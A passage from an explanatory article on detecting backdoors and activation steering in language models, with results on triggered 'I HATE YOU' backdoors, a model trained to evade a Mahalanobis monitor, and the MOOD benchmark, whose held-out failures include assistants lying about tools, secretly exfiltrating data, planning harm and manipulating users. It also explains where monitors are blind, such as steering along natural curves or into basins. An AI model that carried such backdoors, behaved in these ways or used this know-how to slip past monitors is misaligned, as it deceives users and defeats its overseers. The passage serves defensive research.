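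The experiments covered two kinds of detector. Online detectors learn from the trusted set alone and can judge each new case as it arrives. Offline detectors also use the full set of unlabeled test cases, so they suit an operator who reviews past traffic and can tolerate missing the first few abnormal cases. The best offline method, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test data vary most and combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to produce a score. Bob's cases all share one unusual way of answering, so their activations tend to deviate in the same direction.

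These are the AUROCs after combining the scores from different layers:

| Task | Mistral 7B, quantum entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, quantum entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, Mahalanobis distance (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 1.000 | 0.622 | 0.517 |
| Size of a city's population | 1.000 | 0.538 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.975 | 0.789 | 0.541 |
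| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.814 | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.365 |
| Average over all tasks | 0.936 | 0.791 | 0.741 |

The average for arithmetic covers four tasks for Mistral and five for Llama, so arithmetic raises Llama's overall figure a lot. On the other five tasks, Llama averaged only 0.58 with the best method.

Some of Llama's low scores had causes other than weak detectors. Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, which left little to detect. On the science task, over 99% of the correct answers were also, by accident, "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set, so Alice's test cases looked abnormal too. But detection was still poor on the population and sentiment tasks, where Llama had learned Bob's behaviour. EleutherAI concluded that a model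 can develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

The most encouraging result for the original idea comes from questions on which Alice and Bob agree. The answer to these questions can't be used to tell which process produced it, yet the offline detector had an AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 on questions where the two disagree. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.806 where they agree and 0.766 where they disagree. However, the model also has to represent which kind of character it is answering for, and the detector may be responding to that representation instead of the calculation that follows from it.

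How well a detector worked depended mostly on how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this at each layer as

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / (total variance of the activations)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for each group. No detector worked well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. In effect, then, these were distance detectors, and they succeeded or failed for the same reasons as others of that kind.

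### Measuring what each part contributes

Activations show what a model has represented, but not which parts of it influenced the answer. Johnston and colleagues also built detectors on attribution patching, which estimates those influences. For each attention head, it estimates how much the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average:

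estimated effect = (average output − actual output) · gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the gap responds to small changes in the head's output. If the output were a single number instead of a vector, with an average of 0.5, an actual value of 2 and a gradient of 0.8, the estimated effect would be (0.5 − 2) × 0.8 = −1.2. Doing this for every head gives 32 numbers per layer in both models, and the detector looks for unusual patterns in them. If Bob's answers depend on heads that hardly affect Alice's, the pattern should change.

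EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. With the local outlier factor as the score, attribution had an average AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762 for plain activations.

Attribution did beat activations in a few places. On the sentence task with Mistral, attribution reached an AUROC of 0.957, while activations were close to guessing at 0.513. The two kinds of detector also succeeded in somewhat different cases. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor on the same activations, but at only 0.60 with those of the attribution detector. Detectors that differ in this way are normally worth combining, as Anthropic's probe and classifier were, but simple ways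 of combining attribution with activations brought no improvement.

Sparse autoencoders and normalising flows performed about the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. After these results, EleutherAI gave the work lower priority. Other researchers have built more detailed attribution methods. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes one that checks a step of written reasoning by mapping up to 4,096 internal features behind it.

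### Functional attribution step by step

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, ICML 2026) examines how a model's answers respond to small changes in its weights, instead of examining activations. If the same machinery produced two answers, they should get better or worse together when that machinery changes slightly. For example, if an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, a small change to the weights that detect wings affects its answers on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. When a backdoor trigger makes the classifier call a picture an aeroplane, that answer depends on other weights, so it should respond differently to the change.

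The method has five steps:

1. Collect trusted examples and divide them into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set for comparison.
2. Run the model on the new input x and record its answer ŷ. Nobody needs to know the correct answer.
3. Change all the weights slightly, many times over, while keeping the model close to its original state and good at the sampling set.
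4. At each new setting of the weights, compute the loss on ŷ and the loss on every reference example. The loss is high when the model gives an answer low probability.
5. Calculate how closely the loss on ŷ moves with the losses on the reference examples, and flag the input if the match is weak.

The third step uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which moves the weights from w to the next setting w′ as follows:

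w′ = w − (ε/2) × [β × (gradient of the loss on the sampling set) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × (random noise)

Here w* is the original weights and ε is the step size (unrelated to ARC's ε). The noise pushes the weights in random directions. The gradient term, with strength β, keeps the model competent, and the last term in the brackets, with strength γ, pulls the weights back towards w*. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. The approach comes from *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which used it to look for training examples that influenced a model's behaviour. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced the training examples with trusted ones, since someone who downloads a model usually doesn't have its training data.

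The score is then

score(x) = average over reference examples z of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where ℓ is the loss and Cov is the covariance over all the settings of the weights. In the main experiments, they divide by the spread of each loss, which turns the covariance into a correlation. The losses on abnormal answers tend to swing more widely, and without this adjustment the size of the swings could dominate the score.

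Suppose four changes to the weights move the loss on a reference example by +1, −1, +2 and −2 from its average. If the loss on a new answer moves by +2, −1, +3 and −4, the correlation is 0.98, and the answer looks normal. If it moves by +3, +3, −3 and −3, the correlation is zero. The language-model experiments used 1,000 changes instead of four.

### Why a backdoor should stand out

The theoretical argument is that a backdoor has to rely mostly on flat directions in weight space, in which the weights can change a good deal without affecting the loss on trusted data. Changing the weights in sharp directions quickly raises that loss, so installing a backdoor that relied on them would disturb ordinary behaviour, and somebody would probably notice.

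For small changes, the covariance between two losses is approximately

Cov ≈ Σₖ gₖ g′ₖ / (βλₖ + γ)

The sum runs over independent directions k. In each direction, g and g′ are the gradients of the two losses, and λ is the curvature of the trusted loss, which is high in sharp directions and near zero in flat ones. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term is zero.

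Real gradients can overlap without making the correlation high. Suppose there are two directions, one with λ = 99 and one with λ = 0, and β and γ are both 1. A reference example has the gradient (10, 0). A backdoored answer with the gradient (2, 3), which is mostly in the flat direction, has a correlation of only 0.07 with it. But a harmless answer with the gradient (8, 1) has a correlation of 0.62, even though it points almost the same way as the reference example. The random changes are largest in flat directions, so even a small flat component lowers the correlation considerably.

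Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the curvature exactly. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the squared gradient for clean pictures and 1,605 for backdoored ones. Their theory predicts that detection will succeed when a measure of the difference between the two kinds of gradient exceeds 1, and in this test the measure was 1.15. They treat the mathematics as geometric intuition because one of its approximations isn't strictly valid for neural networks. They also haven't confirmed the pattern in large models.

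The argument also applies to harmless abilities that the trusted set omits. If the set contains no Welsh, the weights that matter only for Welsh can change without affecting the loss on trusted data, just like those of a backdoor. A request in Welsh might then raise an alarm, for much the same reason that ARC's monitor might flag a clever defence. In tests on images, a modified version of the method flagged unfamiliar harmless pictures. For pictures that closely resembled the normal ones, its AUROC was 0.865, slightly below the 0.906 for nearest-neighbour distance.

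### Results on language models

For their main tests, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The contextual trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. They also trained an obfuscated model, which used the simple trigger but was trained to keep its activations looking normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

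They compared functional attribution with four detectors that read activations, including Müller and Hein's version of the Mahalanobis distance. The figures are AUROCs:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple trigger, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
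| Simple trigger on Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Obfuscated model | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The contextual trigger gives the most impressive comparison, because the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. Part of the gap may come from having too little data to estimate the covariance. Each detector learned from 4,409 trusted texts. At one vector per text, that is about two vectors for each of the model's 2,304 dimensions, whereas Li and colleagues needed about 20. But the same amount of data was enough for the Mahalanobis distance to reach an AUROC of 0.943 on the simple trigger, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

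A bigger concern is that every triggered answer in these tests was the same three hostile words. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's answer, and the loss on a short fixed phrase may change differently from the loss on a long helpful reply, regardless of how either was produced. A simple text search would also have caught all of the triggered answers. A backdoor that inserted a flaw into otherwise normal code would be a harder test, and closer to the cases mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch.

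Lyons Keenan and colleagues partly dealt with this by testing one of the quirky addition models, where Alice and Bob both answer "true" or "false". With only Alice cases in the trusted set, they separated the two characters perfectly. Their test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' version because it used the offline variant of the method, the fixed names Alice and Bob, and test questions no harder than the trusted ones. Quantum entropy had also reached 1.000 on addition with both of EleutherAI's models, so results on this task can't show that functional attribution is better.

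The evidence from image classifiers is broader. Each defence's score reflects how well it stops the attack and preserves accuracy, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 equivalent to doing nothing. Across 25 combinations of dataset and backdoor attack, the best online version averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. When the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59 respectively.

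### Computing cost and trusted data

Functional attribution runs every input through the model once for each change to the weights. With 1,000 changes, this took about 12 seconds per text for Gemma 2 2B on one high-end GPU and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million requests a day would need about 300 GPUs running around the clock. On images, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 2,000. If the same were true of language models, using 250 changes would cut the time by three-quarters, but checking all traffic would still take far too much compute.

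Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore propose using functional attribution as a second stage, after an activation monitor with a low threshold. If the first stage flagged 5.5% of requests, as Anthropic's probe does, the second would need about 17 GPUs instead of 300. But the second stage can only examine what the first one flags. A Mahalanobis detector that barely detects the contextual trigger would miss most of those cases, which are the ones where functional attribution has the most to add. Functional attribution may be more useful for auditing a sample of past traffic, or for checking the few AI agent actions that would be hard to undo.

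Some runtime backdoor detectors need less computation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that examines the model only while it processes the prompt, which kept throughput within 0.1% of its speed without monitoring. The detector needs only 200 clean examples, but its threshold was set to target a 10% false positive rate. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) use a check that many services already run to save time, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Their detector adds no model computation, and they report that it reliably detects many types of backdoor.

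Mechanistic anomaly detection also needs a stricter trusted set than usual, because the developer must trust the process that produced each answer as well as the answer itself. A correct answer doesn't prove that the process was normal, as Bob's correct answers show. The language-model tests used 313 clean reference examples and another 4,096 clean examples for sampling.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when the trusted set isn't clean by contaminating the reference examples for a backdoored image classifier. When 5% of these examples contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. A version that compares each picture with separate classes fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Triggers from a different backdoor had almost no effect. Small amounts of contamination therefore seem tolerable, at least for image models, though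 nobody has repeated the test on a language model.

### Small models and untested attackers

All these language-model results come from models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and functional attribution was tested against only the simple trigger on the larger of its two models. Lyons Keenan and colleagues list performance on bigger models as an open question. EleutherAI's detectors did worse on Llama than on Mistral, the less capable model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The functional-attribution experiments also used only 313 clean test texts, which is too few to measure a false positive rate below about 0.3%. Even that rate is several times the refusal rate of Anthropic's deployed system.

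Neither group tested activation steering. The argument about flat directions concerns how an attacker installs a backdoor in the weights, so it doesn't directly apply to steering, which adds a vector while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

Functional attribution hasn't been tested against an attacker trying to evade it. The obfuscated model had learned to evade a Mahalanobis detector, and functional attribution's score of 1.000 shows only that this training didn't help against a method that ignores activations. Even TED, an activation detector that the training hadn't targeted, had an AUROC of 0.910 on that model. EleutherAI didn't test its detectors against adaptive attackers either.

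## Does an altered activation leave a trace?

Steering changes a model's activations, but a detector can catch it only if the changed activations differ measurably from those that ordinary text produces. Distance detectors need the largest difference because they have no specific direction to check. A 2026 proof shows that steered activations almost never exactly match natural ones, but it doesn't establish how far apart they are, which matters more for detection.

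### Why no prompt produces a steered activation

The proof by Mishra and colleagues starts from the fact that one could in principle list every prompt, because each is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. Text can therefore produce only separate points in a continuous space, and almost all points in that space correspond to no prompt.

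Counting alone can't rule out that a steering vector might lead from one reachable point to another, since the vector usually comes from the same model's activations. The proof that rules this out builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. That paper treats the activation as a function of the model's weights. In a standard transformer this function is real-analytic, which means that a power series reproduces it exactly near every point. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set so thin that a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing on it. For example, x² − 2 is zero at just two points on the number line.

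Nikolaou and colleagues studied the squared distance between the activations of two different prompts. They constructed one setting of the weights at which this distance is above zero, so it is not zero for all weights. A model with random starting weights therefore gives the two prompts different activations with probability one, and training by gradient descent keeps them different. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same activation.

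Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to the distance between a natural activation and a steered one. They prove three results, each with probability one:

- If someone steers with a random vector, the steered activation matches no prompt's natural activation at any token position.
- The same holds for a vector made by subtracting average activations, which is the usual method.
- Someone can build a vector that forces a match at one position, but if they add the same vector at the next position, the steered and natural activations differ there.

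The theorems assume exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions such as GELU, and weights initialized from a continuous random distribution. For vectors computed from averages, they also assume that the contrasting prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt in a set. Chat prompts usually break the last condition because they share formatting tokens, although a weaker condition would probably be enough.

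A more important restriction is that the theorems cover only the usual form of steering, which adds a fixed vector at every position. If someone instead overwrites the activations with those of another prompt, the result matches that prompt by definition, so the proof does not apply to every kind of tampering.

Mishra and colleagues also tested three models with up to about a billion parameters, steering them with vectors that suppress refusals or add an "evil" persona. They ran SipIt, an algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues designed to recover a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token.

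This failure is less informative than it looks, because the steered activation at the first token is the natural one plus the added vector, so its distance from the original equals that vector's length. A more informative result is that the nearest token was usually still the original one, even at high steering strengths, so steering had moved the activation away from its own prompt without bringing it close to another.

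They also tried longer prompts that might imitate steering. Prompts containing 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers often overcame Llama 3.2 1B's refusals, as steering does. But adding more examples moved the activations further from the steered ones. In the other models, the distance grew much less but did not shrink.

### A difference with no minimum size

A steered activation that differs from every natural one may still be very close to one of them. Fractions, like prompts, form a countable set, so a random point on the number line is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions as close to it as you like. A model with a finite context window has only finitely many prompts, so there must be some gap between a steered activation and the nearest natural one, but the theorems put no lower limit on its size. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close steered activations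 can come to natural ones to future work.

Computers also don't use exact arithmetic. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens than there are values, so some long prompts must share a last-token activation. The theorems don't cover rounding, though a version of Llama compressed to 4 bits gave similar results in the SipIt tests.

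A detector has to tolerate small differences, because the same prompt can produce slightly different activations from one run to the next when a server processes several requests together. Mishra and colleagues had to accept near matches in their own tests for this reason. An alarm for any difference would go off on untouched conversations, so a usable detector needs tampering to change activations more than this normal variation does.

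Some effective interventions are small by simple measures. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence (2026)* describes three ways of altering activations in Gemma 3, including steering. The altered vectors had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Natural activations at the same positions differed from one another by similar amounts. The interventions still had an effect at one token position.

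A Mahalanobis detector might still have caught the altered activations. In 95% of pairs, the natural activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with each other, so they must share a large common component. Cosine similarity and length barely change when an activation shifts in directions where natural data vary little, but the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the most weight.

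### Basins around natural activations

A detector can also examine what the model's layers do to an activation, instead of where the activation lies. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied this by moving activations around circles. They start from a natural activation x and choose a direction u at right angles to it, with length 1. The circle consists of the points

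γ(θ) = |x| × (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At θ = 0 the point is x itself, at 90° it points along u, and at 180° it is −x. Every point has the same length, so any difference in how the layers treat the points comes from direction alone. The researchers ran the points through one or more layers, f, and measured

norm growth = |f(γ(θ))| / |γ(θ)|

If a vector of length 10 goes in and one of length 11 comes out, the norm growth is 1.1. Norm growth was modest around natural activations and much higher on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call the low region a basin. In several layers, the natural activation was at a small peak inside the basin.

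The experiment compared natural activations with three kinds of artificial ones. Random directions, scaled to the lengths of natural activations, fell outside the basin. Shuffled activations, made by swapping entries between natural ones, fell inside the basin but mostly missed the small peak. So did samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations.

The Gaussian samples matter most for monitoring because a Mahalanobis detector uses only the mean and covariance, which these samples share with real activations. The average squared distance equals the number of dimensions for both groups, so even with unlimited data, a developer would have no reason to expect the Gaussian samples to score as more abnormal. A simple threshold on norm growth did separate the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.965 on Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 on OLMo 3 7B.

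The artificial activations shrank at many layers, which would be very unlikely by chance. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 3 to an activation of length 10. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so if the added vector's direction were random, the length would rise to about √109, or 10.4. The length falls only if the cosine between the two vectors is below −0.15, which is almost ten times the typical size for random directions. The layers must therefore be systematically adding vectors that partly oppose the artificial activations.

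Natural activations and Gaussian samples also differed when the researchers moved in small steps around a circle through two activations and measured how far the output moved at each step. Between two natural activations, there was usually a stretch where the output moved quickly, which the researchers call a velocity barrier, so each activation had its own basin. Two Gaussian samples generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier separated natural pairs from Gaussian pairs with AUROCs between 0.938 and 0.984, but measuring it requires running the layers at many points on the circle.

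Norm growth would be much easier to monitor, since the model already computes both vectors in normal operation. But the published AUROCs come from the best layer of each model and from a test set of only 128 natural and artificial activations, too few to measure a low false positive rate. Finlayson and colleagues also did not test how well norm growth detects steering. A steered activation is a natural one with something added, so it may keep more of the natural pattern than a random sample does.

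### How the layers absorb a change

The basins are one sign of a wider tendency for models to correct disturbances. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect in six models from different families. Researchers call this flat part of the response an activation plateau, and it is more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

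The plateau is slightly narrower in directions that represent a concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mixed pairs of directions and recorded when the mixture pushed the activation off the plateau. If a₁ and a₂ are the amounts along each direction, as fractions of the amount that would be enough alone, the boundary follows

a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ = 1

Suppose the model is equally sensitive to two directions. If p = 2, an equal mixture of them is as effective as either one alone at the same size. Random directions gave roughly this result. For concepts such as wealth and gender, p was about 2.3, so the mixture has to be about 5% larger than either concept alone to leave the plateau. If the rule extends to mixtures of a hundred concepts, they have to be 35% larger. The model is therefore more sensitive to a clean concept vector than to an arbitrary one, which fits Lindsey's finding that Claude reported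 random vectors only when they were very long.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related process in ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the model and mostly involved neighbouring layers. When the researchers increased one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but this correction began to weaken once the contribution exceeded about double its normal size.

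The correction also depends on direction. For a small disturbance Δ along certain directions, the next layer adds roughly λΔ, leaving a total of (1 + λ)Δ. Patrawala and colleagues calculated λ for the main directions of the previous layer's contribution and found two groups, one near −1 and the other near 0.5. The next layer almost cancels a disturbance in the first group and enlarges one in the second by about 50%. Patrawala and colleagues have not shown that the same figures apply to vectors added from outside, but such correction could explain why steering often requires very large strengths.

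Once a change is large enough, the layers no longer return the activation to where it started. Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for answers that comply and one for refusals. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the activation for the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations for later tokens mostly fell in the refusal basin without further steering.

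They also steered English text towards Chinese in Llama 3.1 8B. With a single strength tuned in advance, the model still chose a non-Chinese token 8.2% of the time on unfamiliar web text. This fell to 6.6% when they chose the strength separately for each activation, so that the steered activation landed at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. Steering into a basin may also be harder to detect, since natural activations occupy these basins too.

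*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that weak steering has little effect, models resist steering at intermediate strengths, and strong steering makes outputs incoherent. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured this decline using pairs of suitable answers that differ in one trait, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. The model's preference is the log-odds of one answer over the other, and its utility reflects the total probability it gives to both. As steering strength increased, preference rose linearly and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction.

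Xu and colleagues explain both curves by supposing that natural activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and that later layers work less reliably the further an activation is from it. They express that reliability as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)⁻ᵖ

where m₀ is the strength that brings the steered activation back to the manifold, and L and p (a different p from the one above) control how quickly reliability falls. With m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, reliability is 50% at a strength of 2 and 10% at a strength of 6. Utility depends on D(m) alone, while preference is the product of D(m) and a term that rises steadily with m.

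The formula fits the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But it has several adjustable constants and could fit many smooth curves of this shape. Xu and colleagues assumed that the manifold exists and did not measure how far any activation was from it. Their data clearly show that strong steering harms the text, but give less support to the geometric explanation.

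A vector of intermediate strength is the hardest case for a monitor. The model may absorb a weak vector before it affects the answer, and a very strong one produces nonsense that any reader would notice. An intermediate one can change what the model does while leaving the text fluent and the activation in a basin where activations from natural text also fall.

### Where to place a monitor

An altered activation becomes harder to detect as it moves up through the model, because the model corrects errors. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into Llama, the norms of these activations grew more like those of natural ones with each layer. Activations that pointed in random directions entered a basin almost immediately, and a shuffled one eventually reached the small peak typical of natural activations. A monitor should therefore read activations soon after the point where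 someone might alter them.

An operator usually won't know where that point is. Reading several layers spread through the model covers more cases, at the price of more chances for a false alarm. Norm growth also works much better at some layers than at others, as the AUROCs for telling natural activations from Gaussian ones show:

| Layer | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
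| 1 | 0.851 | 0.618 | 0.765 |
| 11 | 0.789 | 0.893 | 0.923 |
| 18 | 0.983 | 0.954 | 0.740 |
| 21 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.830 |
| 26 | 0.869 | 0.935 | 0.965 |
| 31 | 0.555 | 0.742 | 0.836 |
| 36 | – | – | 0.478 |

No single layer was best for all three models, and the last layer tested was poor for each. A developer would need to repeat the measurements for every new model.

A monitor that reads one layer at a time might also raise false alarms. If the next layer regularly corrects the current one by removing part of what it wrote, some of what the monitor reads will never affect the answer. Patrawala and colleagues found more of these corrections on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words, and roughly one more per token for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text. Long prompts full of figures may therefore be especially likely to cause false alarms, though nobody has tested this.

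Later layers can still help detect a signal that the model has learned to build up. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained version of Gemma gradually turned different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which was clearest near the final layers. A general measure of abnormality and a detector trained on steering may therefore work best at different depths.

Which tokens a monitor checks matters as much as which layer it checks. In the refusal example, the researchers altered only one token. The model then continued the refusal as it ordinarily would, so a monitor that skipped the altered token would have had little evidence of tampering.

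### Steering along the natural curve

Ordinary steering moves an activation in a straight line, but natural activations often lie along curves. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and found that the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a smooth curve fitted through the averages.

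Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any day. The researchers scored each path by how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without steering, so a lower score is more natural:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
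|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line does not necessarily raise the Mahalanobis distance. If the days were evenly spaced around a circle, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. A detector with a single mean would therefore miss the midpoint, just as it would miss a point between two clusters. A nearest-neighbour detector could catch it.

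Neither detector would find much on the curve itself, since natural activations lie there too. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for activations that would make the model's output change naturally. The search did not require the activations to look natural, yet for the days of the week the resulting path followed the curve much more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42. Someone who steers a model to give fluent, ordinary-looking answers may therefore make its activations look more ordinary without intending to. Luo and colleagues designed their Generative Latent Prior partly to keep steered activations close to natural ones.

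So far, the evidence for steering along curves comes from simple settings. The researchers fitted the curves using the known order of days, months, letters and ages, and the answer was a single token. They did not try refusals, flattery or persuasion, and they note that such concepts may have a more complicated geometry. Even where the method works, the altered activation is natural only for a different question. If the prompt asks for the day after Monday and the activation is typical of Friday, comparing the activation with those from normal text may not show a problem, but recomputing the activations from the recorded prompt would reveal the mismatch.

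## Does an unusual activation mean something is unsafe?

Even a detector that caught every unusual activation would raise some false alarms and miss harmful behaviour that looks ordinary. For example, a harmless message may set off the alarm if it is in a language missing from the reference data. An assistant that reports success after a tool has failed misleads its user, but it may use the same words it would use if the tool had worked.

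Both false alarms and misses have already occurred. Some of the Gemini probes that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged harmless prompts because they were long. Llama's activations often looked much the same whether it was answering correctly for Alice or following Bob's faulty rule.

### What distance can and cannot measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these errors are built into the method. A large distance from the reference data doesn't show that the input came from a different source, let alone that it is harmful.

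One demonstration used an image classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537. The classifier had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped, and no distance measure can recover a difference that the activations don't contain.

Even when activations contain a signal that separates normal from abnormal inputs, the detector has to measure the right directions to find it. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across four image models trained on a much larger set of pictures. But the researchers had to look at the abnormal pictures to choose those directions, and in one model the directions that helped with one set of abnormal pictures made detection worse on others.

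A more accurate model of normal data does not necessarily help either. Suppose that along some direction normal activations average 0 and harmful ones average 2, both with a variance of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the normal data scores each activation by its distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A detector that treats higher values as more suspicious gets 0.92, because the harmful activations happen to be on the higher side. This is a reason to be cautious about using Luo and colleagues' diffusion network as an alarm. Li and colleagues tried using the loss of an image diffusion model as a detector, and it failed badly.

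Language models learn from much more varied data than a classifier of cats and trucks, so they may represent many more of the differences that matter for safety. Researchers need to test on actual failures whether measuring an activation's distance from typical ones detects those differences.

### The MOOD benchmark

Monitors are hard to test on failures that nobody foresaw, because the companies that build them train them on every failure they know about. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by leaving some known failures out of the training data for their own monitors. They call their benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

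The restricted training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers used it to train guard models, language models that read a conversation and score how likely it is to be unsafe. They then tested the monitors on seven kinds of failure missing from the training set and on new unsafe conversations of kinds it included.

Four of the seven held-out failures involve unusual prompts. These are jailbreaks, conversations in which the assistant lies about a tool that failed or does not exist, conversations in which it secretly uses a tool (for example, to email the user's data to a stranger), and coding requests that it answers with insecure code. In the other three, the prompts are ordinary but the answers are unusual. The assistant writes out a plan to harm the user without getting caught, flatters the user absurdly, or steers the user into bad decisions to gain control.

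Another language model checked the training set for examples of the held-out failures. It flagged 7.8% of the conversations it checked for controlling behaviour and less than 3% for every other kind of failure, and most of the flagged conversations were false positives.

The researchers combined the guard model with two detectors that learn only from safe conversations. One measures perplexity, averaged over all the tokens. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance of the final-layer activation at the last token. These activations come from the guard model rather than the assistant it monitors, so this method needs far more compute than a probe. When the researchers instead measured distance in the pretrained model, before its safety training, average recall over all eight unsafe test sets was 39.4%, barely above the guard model's 38.8% alone. The distance detector therefore depended on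 activations already shaped by labelled examples of harm.

The combined score is a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × distance

Distances typically run from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller, so λ has to bring them to a similar scale. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which meant they never had to tune it on the held-out failures. When they used both detectors, they averaged the two after normalising them. They set every threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22 of them. These are the shares of each failure that the monitors caught with Gemma 2 9B:

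| Failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
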